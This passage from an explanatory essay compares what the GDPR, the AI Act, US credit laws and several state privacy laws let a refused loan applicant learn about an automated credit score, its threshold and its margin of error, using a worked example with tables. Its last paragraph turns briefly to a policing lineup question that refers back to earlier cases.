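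Even then, it seems easier for Ana to find out the threshold than the score's margin of error. The bank would find it hard to explain the part a score played in a refusal without mentioning that it refuses everyone above a certain score. The margin of error is less obviously a "main element" of the decision. The Act requires developers to give the bank information about accuracy, including, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular people or groups, but it doesn't require the bank to pass that information on to Ana.

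### Reasons without numbers in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

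The commentary also describes ways to choose which factors to report. In one, the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind them. Suppose the bank scores applicants in points and approves anyone with at least 98.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 25 | 15 |
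| Income | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Existing debts | 22 | 24 | 2 |
| Savings | 18 | 15 | None |
| Total | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The letter would probably list missed payments first and income second. If the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, Ana now knows what to dispute, which she would not have learned from "24 percent". But if she has it removed and gains the full 15 points, her total is still only 95, and the bank refuses her again. The letter did not include her 80 points or the pass mark of 98, so she could not have known that correcting the error would still leave her below it.

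The lender also doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against her. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding whether the residence was too short. Because the reasons must come from the factors scored, Ana's nine years in the same flat could never appear in the letter. She couldn't conclude from their absence that the bank had ignored them, since the letter lists only a few factors.

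Under a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score and refused someone partly because of information from a credit agency must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the person's score. The person can get a free copy of the agency's report within 60 days and dispute mistakes, which the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. Ben would need this right. But a credit score of 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 is not a probability, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its cut-off. It is less clear whether the duty to disclose covers a score from a bank's own model that combines a credit report with answers from the application form. After the agency corrects a mistake, the lender has no duty to reopen the application, so the person may have to apply again.

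### State laws that stop short of the bank

Some states have gone further. Since 31 July 2025, people in Minnesota have been able to question an important decision that a company makes about them using automated profiling. The company must give the reason and, where feasible, tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. They can also see the data used and, if it was wrong, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. This gives them both recourse and contestation, including the reconsideration that the federal credit laws lack.

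Unfortunately for Ana, the Minnesota law exempts banks and credit unions, as well as data that federal financial privacy law already covers. In July 2026, Connecticut introduced a similar right to question automated decisions, also with exemptions for banks. The states were trying not to regulate the same companies twice, but a borrower turned down by a bank may now have weaker rights than someone turned down by another kind of business.

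Two larger schemes start on 1 January 2027. California's privacy rules will let people ask how an automated system used their data in a significant decision, and the answer may include the system's output about them. The California rules also exclude much of the data that banks hold. Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that will give people notice of an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and a human review.

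### The order in which to use these rights

| Rule | The score | The threshold | The uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, as personal data | Perhaps, through the explanation | No ruling requires it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, but a right to contest | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Perhaps, through the explanation | Perhaps, through the explanation | Arguable, as a "risk" |
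| AI Act, Article 86 | Perhaps | Probably | Doubtful |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No, only reasons | No | No |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Often, if it is a credit score | No | No |
| Minnesota's privacy law | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |

In the EU, Ana would do best to request her file first. It is free, includes the score, and may reveal a factual mistake. She can then ask which changes would have altered the result, and by how many points, which may give her the threshold. It makes sense to contest the decision only after that, because "I don't agree with 24 percent" gives a human reviewer much less to examine than "your limit is 20, and you ignored nine years of rent payments".

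She would still lack one figure, the number of past borrowers behind the forecast. Anyone who knows a little statistics can use it to work out the margin of error, and the bank gives away almost nothing by disclosing it. A case before the Court of Justice could settle whether "meaningful information" includes this number. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, could issue guidelines on this sooner, though they would not bind the courts. A statement from the European Commission about when Article 86 starts to apply would spare applicants and banks an argument that won't matter to either after 2027.

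In the United States, regulators could make most of the needed change by amending the commentary on refusal letters to require lenders that use a score to state the applicant's score and the pass mark next to the reasons. In policing, the most useful ruling would be one from an appeal court, in a case like Dillon's, on whether a lineup built around a match can corroborate that match. If it can, the police can satisfy the rule in *Osorio* by showing a witness such a lineup of six photographs.
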